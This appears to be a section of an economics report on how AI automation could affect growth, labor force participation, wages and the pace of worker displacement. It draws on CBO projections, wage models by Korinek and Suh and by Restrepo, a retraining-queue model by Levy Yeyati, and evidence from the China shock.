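In an ordinary economy with a capital share of 0.4, doubling capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 32 percent, because each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before. If AI can replace workers, building more computers adds to both capital and labor. Doubling both doubles output, so the economy can grow as fast as it can build computers and the power plants to run them.

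Growth accelerates further if AI also does research. A larger economy can run more AI researchers, who find more ways to raise productivity, which makes the economy larger. Suppose growth starts at 3 percent a year and the rate doubles each time output doubles. The first doubling takes 23 years, the next about 12, then 6, then 3. Mathematically, output becomes infinite after 46 years. Economists call this hyperbolic growth. Shortages of energy, materials or something else would stop the acceleration, but growth could be very fast before then.

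In 2024, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about whether AI could cause "explosive growth", meaning economic growth far above historical rates. Karger and colleagues report that the two gave it roughly even odds of happening by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labor. Erdil and Besiroglu also thought that regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend could prevent it.

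In such an economy, the adjustment channels hardly affect output. Suppose AI does the work of 1.7 billion people alongside 170 million human workers. If half of the humans retired, total labor would shrink by 4.5 percent and output by about 3 percent. Without AI, the same retirements would cut output by about a third. Shorter hours or lower immigration would have similarly small effects in the AI economy, so a forecaster can leave them out of an output forecast without much error.

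The same omission would be a serious mistake in a forecast of people's incomes. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes an economy in which productivity could grow more than 18 percent a year while wages collapsed unless governments redistributed income. Displaced workers in that economy would have little effect on GDP, but their incomes would depend on how it was distributed.

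The argument changes if some work still needs people. Suppose AI does 90 percent of every job, but a person has to do the remaining 10 percent and nothing can substitute for it. Each worker can then produce at most ten times as much as before, however many computers the country builds. Once output reached that limit, losing 10 percent of workers would reduce it by 10 percent, compared with about 6 percent under growth accounting for an ordinary economy. Participation's importance for growth therefore depends on whether AI can do all the work or only nearly all of it.

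Yango's model of aging and AI is unusual because AI affects how much people work. AI leads families in the model to have slightly more children, and parents spend some of their working time raising them. But everyone has a job while young and stops working when old, so the model has no unemployment and no choice of when to retire.

### The official projection

CBO's latest ten-year projection, published in February 2026, projects that AI will raise productivity while the labor force grows slowly. According to the American Enterprise Institute, CBO adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth for AI from 2026 to 2036. Fortune reported that this makes output in 2036 1 percent larger than it would have been without AI.

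CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that GDP will grow 1.8 percent a year on average from 2027 to 2036. Labor force participation falls from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036, entirely because of changes in the makeup of the population. Unemployment rises to 4.6 percent in 2026 and returns to 4.2 percent, CBO's estimate of its normal level, in 2032.

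CBO estimates the effects of AI and the labor force on growth separately, then adds them up. AI raises productivity, while aging and lower immigration hold back the number of workers. Falling participation lowers growth by only about 0.05 percentage points a year, half of what AI adds. In the projection, nobody leaves the labor force because of AI, and by 2032 anyone it has displaced has found other work or been offset in total employment by someone else who has.

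The immigration assumption may matter more. CBO expects more people to enter the United States than leave it through 2029, but later estimates suggest that net migration was negative in 2026. If 60 percent of migrants work, a year with net migration 1 million below the projection would shrink the labor force by about 0.35 percent and output by about 0.2 percent. Five such years would cancel the entire gain in output that CBO expects from AI. Average income would fall much less than output because the population would be smaller too.

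Federal Reserve economists Murray and Vidangos (2026), in *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth*, expect the labor force to grow at close to zero. It grew 2.5 to 3 percent a year for much of the 1970s, according to Federal Reserve data published with their note. With so little labor force growth, any growth in the economy's capacity would have to come from output per worker. Employment would be almost as likely to fall as to rise in any given month, even with steady unemployment.

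Budget forecasts often assume that workers stay employed, too. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario in which productivity grows 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the past decade. The federal deficit then falls to 3.7 percent of GDP in 2035 instead of 6.2 percent. The scenario assumes full employment, with workers moving gradually into new jobs. A study reported in Bove's *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt* (2026) is more careful because it accounts for a shrinking labor force and longer lives, which offset part of the saving.

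The table shows what each group of forecasters assumes about the people AI displaces and about the supply of labor.

| Forecast | Displaced workers | Hours and retirement | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu; Aghion and Bunel; Arnon | All find equally valuable work | Unchanged by AI | Not included |
| OECD | Outside the estimate, which covers output per worker | Outside the estimate | Outside the estimate |
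| Korinek and colleagues | Change occupation or stay unemployed | No early retirement | No response to AI |
| Explosive-growth models | Hardly affect output | Hardly affect output | Hardly affects output |
| Yango | No unemployment | Hours respond, retirement age fixed | None |
| CBO | Unemployment back to normal by 2032 | Participation follows the population's makeup | Set in advance |

### Subtracting the missing workers

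A reader could adjust the growth forecasts for people who stop working. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected labor force participation to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. That would leave 11.3 percent fewer workers than if participation stayed constant, which would lower labor growth by about 0.5 points a year over 24 years. With a labor share of 0.6, annual output growth would be 0.3 points lower.

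Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall to AI, which is 0.15 points a year. This is large compared with several estimates of what AI will add:

| | Effect on annual growth (points) |
|---|---|
| AI's half of the fall in participation | −0.15 |
| Acemoglu | +0.07 |
| CBO | +0.10 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | +0.12 |
| Arnon, average to 2035 | +0.15 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | +0.51 |
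| Aghion and Bunel | +0.68 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | +2.10 |

On these figures, the loss of workers would make output 3.5 percent smaller by 2050. That is more than the nearly 3 percent that Arnon expects AI to have added by 2055, and at least twice the gain that Acemoglu expects. Allowing capital to adjust would enlarge the gains and the loss in the same proportion, so the comparison would not change.

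But the comparison mixes two different scenarios. The 55 percent figure is for AI that surpasses people at most tasks, while Acemoglu's 0.07 points are for AI that can profitably do less than 5 percent of the economy's work. AI that weak would be unlikely to push 10 million people out of the labor force. The 0.15 points should instead be compared with the estimates for powerful AI at the bottom of the table, and they are a small correction to those.

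Subtracting the effect of a smaller workforce from a growth forecast counts the loss twice if the forecast already includes it. The surveyed economists predicted GDP and participation together, so their forecast of 3.5 percent growth under rapid AI progress reflects the smaller workforce. CBO's growth forecast also includes the decline in participation it expects from aging.

A less obvious kind of double counting arises because AI does the work the displaced people used to do. In the economy of 100 workers, suppose that none of the ten displaced workers finds another job. Firms still produce everything they produced before. Yet subtracting the ten workers' pay, 6 percent of output, from the formula's 2 percent gain suggests that output falls by 4 percent. The calculation has left out the new computers:

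| Contribution to output | All ten find other work | None finds work |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost of the tasks | +2% | +2% |
| New AI capital | +4% | +4% |
| Labor | 0 | −6% |
| Total | +6% | 0 |

The subtraction is right if the forecaster also adds the capital that replaced the workers. Without that step, it is right only if the AI capital is not new, for example because firms bought computers instead of equipment they would have used to produce something else. Firms now seem to be both adding capital and buying computers in place of other equipment. Carollo and colleagues report a sharp rise in data center investment, which adds capital, but also higher prices for memory chips, which make other equipment more expensive.

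People who leave work for reasons unrelated to AI are simpler to account for. When an aging population retires, no machine takes over its work, so any forecast that assumed constant participation should subtract all of the lost labor. The same is true of people who stop working because AI has made them rich enough to prefer leisure, although few of them would see the lost output as a drawback.

The 3.5 percent is best understood as the output the country would forgo if workers displaced by AI did not find other work. It may overstate that loss because it values their work at average pay. If the jobs they could have moved to paid a quarter less than average, the country would forgo about 2.7 percent. Most of the task-based forecasts already include that output.

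## Whether adjustment works in reverse, and in time

The failed shortage forecasts show that a labor market can close a large gap between workers and jobs, but not that it would close a gap caused by AI, which would leave too many workers instead of too many vacancies. Pay can rise further than it can fall. AI might also do the jobs displaced workers would move into, and might spread faster than people can change occupations.

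### How far pay can fall

Higher pay can always end a labor shortage, since employers who cannot afford it stop hiring. A surplus of workers is harder to end because pay can fall only until it reaches the legal minimum or people prefer not to work, and people without jobs still need an income.

How soon pay falls to a floor depends on how high it starts. Suppose the minimum wage is $15 an hour, and supply and demand have the same elasticities as in the earlier wage examples (0.3 and 0.5).

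| Current hourly pay | Largest legal pay cut | Largest fall in demand that a pay cut could offset |
|---|---|---|
| $15.50 | 3% | 3% |
| $18 | 17% | 14% |
| $30 | 50% | 43% |

If demand falls further than this, some people who want to work at $15 an hour cannot find a job. The minimum wage does little to limit how far pay can fall in most jobs exposed to AI, which pay older workers an average of about $35 an hour for a 40-hour week.

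Many people would stop working before their pay fell to the legal minimum. In *Too fast to adjust*, Eduardo Levy Yeyati (2026) uses an estimate by Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais, who offered job applicants randomly varied combinations of pay and hours. The applicants valued the time a full-time job would take at 58 percent of the pay they could expect. On that estimate, a typical applicant would rather not work once pay fell by more than about 40 percent, though someone with a mortgage and no savings would probably accept a deeper cut. People who stop working also gain time, so their loss is smaller than their lost pay.

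Whether pay gets that low depends on what it costs to do the same work with AI. If work that takes a person an hour costs $25 to do with AI, competition can push pay down to $25 an hour, and people who accept that can keep their jobs. If it costs $5, few people would accept a wage low enough to win the work back.

### When AI can do the new jobs too

Most of the adjustments that closed past gaps would help displaced workers only if those workers could move to work that machines cannot do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as that work runs out. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task people can.

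Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other, just as more billing software in a hospital cannot replace missing nurses. Automation therefore raises wages at first, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. But it also leaves the same number of people sharing fewer tasks, which eventually lowers wages.

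People stay scarce, and earn more than machines do, as long as:

capital ÷ share of tasks automated > labor ÷ share of tasks left to people

The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labor. If capital doesn't grow, people lose their advantage when machines can do 82 percent of tasks, since 4.6 ÷ 0.82 and 1 ÷ 0.18 are both about 5.6. The table uses the model's wage formula, with the starting wage set to 100.

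| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if capital stays the same | Wage if capital doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 61% (starting point) | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

In the middle column, output grows by 31 percent while wages fall by 64 percent. Doubling the capital stock turns the fall in wages into a rise at 80 percent automation but hardly helps at 90 percent.

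Wages therefore depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation. If some tasks always remain for people, and the share left to them shrinks by 1 percent a year, wages grow about 2 percent a year. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages can keep growing in the long run as long as that share shrinks by less than 18 percent a year. That limit generously assumes that capital earns 50 percent a year, before wear and tear, once machines do nearly everything. If capital earned 30 percent, the limit would be 8 percent a year.

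If human abilities have an upper limit, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse no matter how much the economy saves. When full automation takes 20 years in the simulations, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the end. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages also collapse in that case, but they start to recover around year 9, after investment catches up. Scarce land or minerals make the outlook worse because they limit how much capital the economy can build.

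### Wages and the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about the level of wages. He assumes that AI can do all work, but that computing power (compute) is limited. A person who does a task frees the compute that AI would have used, and competition limits the person's wage to the value of that compute. If the compute needed to replicate an hour of an accountant's work costs $30, the accountant earns no more than $30 an hour, even if the economy grows tenfold. Labor's share of income then falls toward zero without wages falling to zero.

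Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than they did before AI. If their earnings fell below that level, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they had produced before. This argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that AI companies have made more expensive, although he expects AI to increase the supply of such resources.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that the argument starts from an economy with no automation. Today's economy is already partly automated, and going from there to full automation could make workers worse off. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation, as the argument would allow, but it is 64 percent below the wage at the start of the simulations.

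How soon these limits would apply depends partly on the supply of compute. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10^22. Matching the brains of 170 million American workers would therefore take at least 170 times that capacity. This comparison is more relevant to seeing, moving and handling objects, which people find easy but machines find hard. It is a poor guide to office work, because a computer needs one operation for a sum that may take a brain billions. If perceptual and physical tasks need enough compute, people could go on doing them for a long time, and labor would keep a share of income.

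In Restrepo's model, the limit on compute also affects how suddenly pay changes. Wages adjust gradually if AI can already do a task but compute is too scarce to use it everywhere. If compute is plentiful, firms automate a task as soon as AI can do it, and pay for the skill it requires can drop at once.

### Work that people want a person to do

Customers may prefer a person for some work even when AI can do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as priest and judge. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible.

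Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive if AI were much better. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superior AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but much weaker for sport, since people don't watch a race just for the finishing times.

The income from such work could be substantial. Workers as a group now earn about 60 percent of output. Suppose people in a fully automated economy spent 20 percent of its output on services from other people, and all the money went to the workers. Workers would earn as much in total as they do now once output had tripled. At 10 percent, output would have to grow sixfold. Either way, a large part of the workforce would have to move into these services.

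*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will also be needed to decide what AI should do, check its work and take legal responsibility for it. Checking is a less secure source of jobs than sport, because the checking jobs last only while people check AI's work better, or more credibly, than another AI system could.

People may also keep their jobs for longer than comparisons of one person with one AI system suggest. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives an example in which coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Each person working alone has an overall productivity of only 1.8 because their weaker skill holds them back, but a team with equal numbers of both has a productivity of 5. An AI system that scored 3 at both tasks would outperform each person working alone but not the team, unless copies of the AI cooperated much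 better than people do. In the paper's wider model, employment changes gradually when AI replaces workers inside mixed firms, but can fall suddenly when firms made up entirely of AI systems outcompete human ones.

### How fast adoption displaces workers

Past labor market gaps often took a decade or more to close. AI could displace people much faster than that, even if the total number displaced were the same. Levy Yeyati isolates the effect of speed by fixing how much work AI eventually takes over and changing only how long the transition takes.

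New technologies tend to spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, fastest when half of the eventual adoption has happened, then slowly again. The formula for this curve is:

yearly rise in adoption = speed × share adopted × share not yet adopted

At the halfway point both shares are one half, so adoption rises by a quarter of the speed each year. This gives the largest number of workers displaced in any year:

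peak yearly displacement = share of work automated × speed ÷ 4

If AI takes over 20 percent of tasks, the peak is 2 percent of the workforce a year at a speed of 0.4 and 5 percent at a speed of 1. The last column uses Levy Yeyati's assumption of 35 percent.

| Speed | Years from 10% to 90% adoption | Peak displacement if AI takes over 20% of tasks | Peak displacement if AI takes over 35% of tasks |
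|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14.6 | 1.5% a year | 2.6% a year |
| 0.4 | 11.0 | 2.0% a year | 3.5% a year |
| 1 | 4.4 | 5.0% a year | 8.8% a year |

In a labor force of 170 million, 2 percent is 3.4 million people a year and 5 percent is 8.5 million. Retirees might be 2 percent of staff a year, so not replacing them would cover the lower figure but not the higher one.

### How a queue becomes permanent exit

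Retraining needs teachers, course places and licensing bodies, and governments and firms cannot add these quickly. In Levy Yeyati's model, a displaced worker who faces no queue takes about 9.5 months on average to retrain and find work, based on records from a federal training program. But the model's retraining system as a whole can return at most 2.6 percent of the workforce to jobs each year. The table uses his formula to show what happens as more people need retraining.

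| People retraining (share of workforce) | People who finish each year (share of workforce) | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 11 months |
| 2% | 1.6% | 15 months |
| 6% | 2.5% | 29 months |
| 10% | 2.6% | 46 months |

Five times as many people in the queue, 10 percent instead of 2 percent, raises the number who finish by only about 60 percent.

While they wait, workers can leave the labor force, for example through early retirement or disability insurance. A longer wait makes staying less attractive, and so does the lower pay that results when many retrained people reach the same employers at about the same time. Leaving is permanent in the model, so a temporary queue can cause a lasting fall in employment.

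About 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labor force for good at a transition speed of 0.3, compared with 26 percent at a speed of 1. In a labor force of 170 million, that is about 4.3 million people in the slower transition and 13.9 million in the faster one, although AI takes over the same amount of work in both. With half the retraining capacity, the shares rise to 24 and 45 percent.

Levy Yeyati chose the model's 8 percent input to match a 2024 survey of displaced American workers, in which the share who had left the labor force ranged from 4 percent among those aged 20 to 34 to 18 percent among those aged 55 to 67. The model produces the increase to 26 percent.

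Faster adoption also brings the productivity gains sooner. The faster transition would be worthwhile only if AI eventually raised labor productivity by at least 7.2 percent. That threshold counts leisure as a benefit for people who leave work, and it rises to 12 percent if only output counts. Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with estimates ranging from 1.4 to 9.4 percent.

Firms have little reason to take the queue into account. At the peak of the slower transition, each additional displaced worker costs other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later the cost falls to 0.46 years, so society could benefit from waiting even when a firm gains by automating immediately. Doubling retraining capacity would reduce the cost at the peak to 0.31 years.

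These figures depend on a retraining capacity that nobody has measured. The federal program trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 program year, while the model's capacity equals about 4.5 million people a year. Most people change jobs without such a program, so the larger figure may be reasonable, but it could also be far too high or too low. The productivity gain needed also depends on the amount of automation, and falls from 7.2 to 3.8 percent if AI takes over 25 percent of tasks instead of 35 percent. In the model, AI does not increase demand in the industries that hire displaced workers, which may make the results too pessimistic. AI also never takes the jobs those workers retrain for, which may make the results too optimistic.

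### American regions after the China shock

The best-documented recent case of slow adjustment to a fall in demand for workers is the "China shock", the rise in Chinese imports that hit American manufacturing in the 1990s and 2000s. By 2011 it had eliminated 1 million US manufacturing jobs and 2.4 million US jobs overall, according to an MIT News *Q&A* with the economist David Autor. Many economists had expected displaced workers to move to other industries and regions, which would have spread the losses thinly.

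In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) compared local labor markets with different exposure to Chinese imports. Import competition stopped growing around 2010, but employment rates and incomes in the more exposed areas were still lower in 2019. The competition had reduced the share of adults in factory jobs by 1.54 percentage points since 2000. About 86 percent of this loss appeared as a lower overall employment rate, so work outside manufacturing made up for only about 14 percent.

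Few people moved away, and numbers fell only among immigrants and American-born adults aged 25 to 39. Government benefits rose, mostly through Social Security and Medicare, but replaced little of the lost income. Areas with fewer college graduates or a narrower range of industries did worse. Autor and colleagues found similarly lasting effects in coal regions, where employment rates were still low more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980, and in places hit hard by the 2007 to 2009 recession.

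Jobs eventually returned to the exposed areas, but most went to people other than the workers who had lost theirs. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. They found that by 2019, new jobs outside manufacturing had more than replaced the lost factory jobs, and that young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs had filled almost all of them. Former factory workers were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to stop working or take lower-paid jobs, and less likely to take a job in another region. Much of the new work was in low-paying services such as restaurants, shops, schools and health care.

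New entrants also closed the gap that forecasters had predicted in nursing. It didn't matter who filled those vacancies, because new graduates were as useful to patients as the older nurses who stayed. But when jobs are scarce, new entrants can restore total employment without helping the people who lost their jobs. An analyst who checked only the number of jobs in these regions in 2019 would have concluded that adjustment had worked.

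AI could displace people much faster. If the 2.4 million jobs disappeared over about ten years, the average loss was 240,000 a year, or 0.16 percent of the labor force. A peak of 2 percent a year would be more than ten times as large.

Other differences favor workers displaced by AI. They are more educated on average than factory workers were, and probably less concentrated in small places with one main industry. Results from other countries show that growing demand can limit the damage. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer manufacturing jobs than the United States because they sold much more to China, and some Japanese regions gained jobs because their firms could import cheaper parts. The American estimates compare regions with each other, so they do not measure how much the shock reduced employment nationally.

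### Response times and the speed of AI

The table compares how long the adjustment channels have taken, or would take in the examples and projections covered earlier.

| Channel | When workers are scarce | When jobs are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | About 10 months to halve a 5% gap, in the engineering example | About 4.5 years for 3% inflation to reduce a frozen salary by 12.5% |
| Retirement | 10 years for participation at 65 and over to rise from 13.2% to 18.5% | Immediate for people who can afford it, but not available to others |
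| Training and choice of occupation | 10 years for yearly nursing graduates to rise from 74,000 to 181,000 | About 9.5 months without a queue, several years with a long one |
| Migration and offshoring | A few years for migration, if the government allows it | 3 years for net migration to fall from 3.3 million to −0.6 million, mainly because of policy |
| Demand and productivity | About 8 years before firms adopt a profitable technology, in the Japanese projection | 15 years for new jobs to replace those lost, in the German projection |

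Most of these adjustments take between a few years and 15 years. At speeds of 0.3 or 0.4, AI adoption takes 11 to 15 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, so the adjustments would have time to absorb much of the displacement. At a speed of 1, adoption takes 4.4 years, and only migration, early retirement and short courses could happen fast enough to help. Migration and early retirement would help mainly by reducing the number of workers.

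How fast firms are adopting AI is uncertain. A survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found that 46 percent of American adults used large language models at work by mid-2025. Levy Yeyati notes that generative AI has spread through workplaces faster than personal computers did. But using a chatbot doesn't necessarily automate a task. If adoption in the model were already at 46 percent, displacement would be close to its peak, at about 3.4 million people a year, assuming an adoption speed of 0.4 and 20 percent of tasks automated. The payroll data show no displacement on that scale, as total employment at the firms studied has grown since 2022.

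Cost may also slow adoption. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The analysis covered only visual tasks, and software that needs no cameras or other equipment is cheaper to introduce.

So far, employers have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer beginners, who can change direction more easily than the factory workers could. Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, finds that young people's choice of first occupation reduces the long-run effect of automation on relative wages. But beginners also learn skills they need for later jobs, and automating one occupation can lead to more automation further up the career ladder.

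Better data could show early which adoption path AI is following. Adoption would take about two years to rise from 10 to 20 percent at a speed of 0.4, but only about ten months at a speed of 1. To tell the two apart, statistical agencies would have to measure the share of tasks that AI does in place of people, rather than the share of people who use AI.
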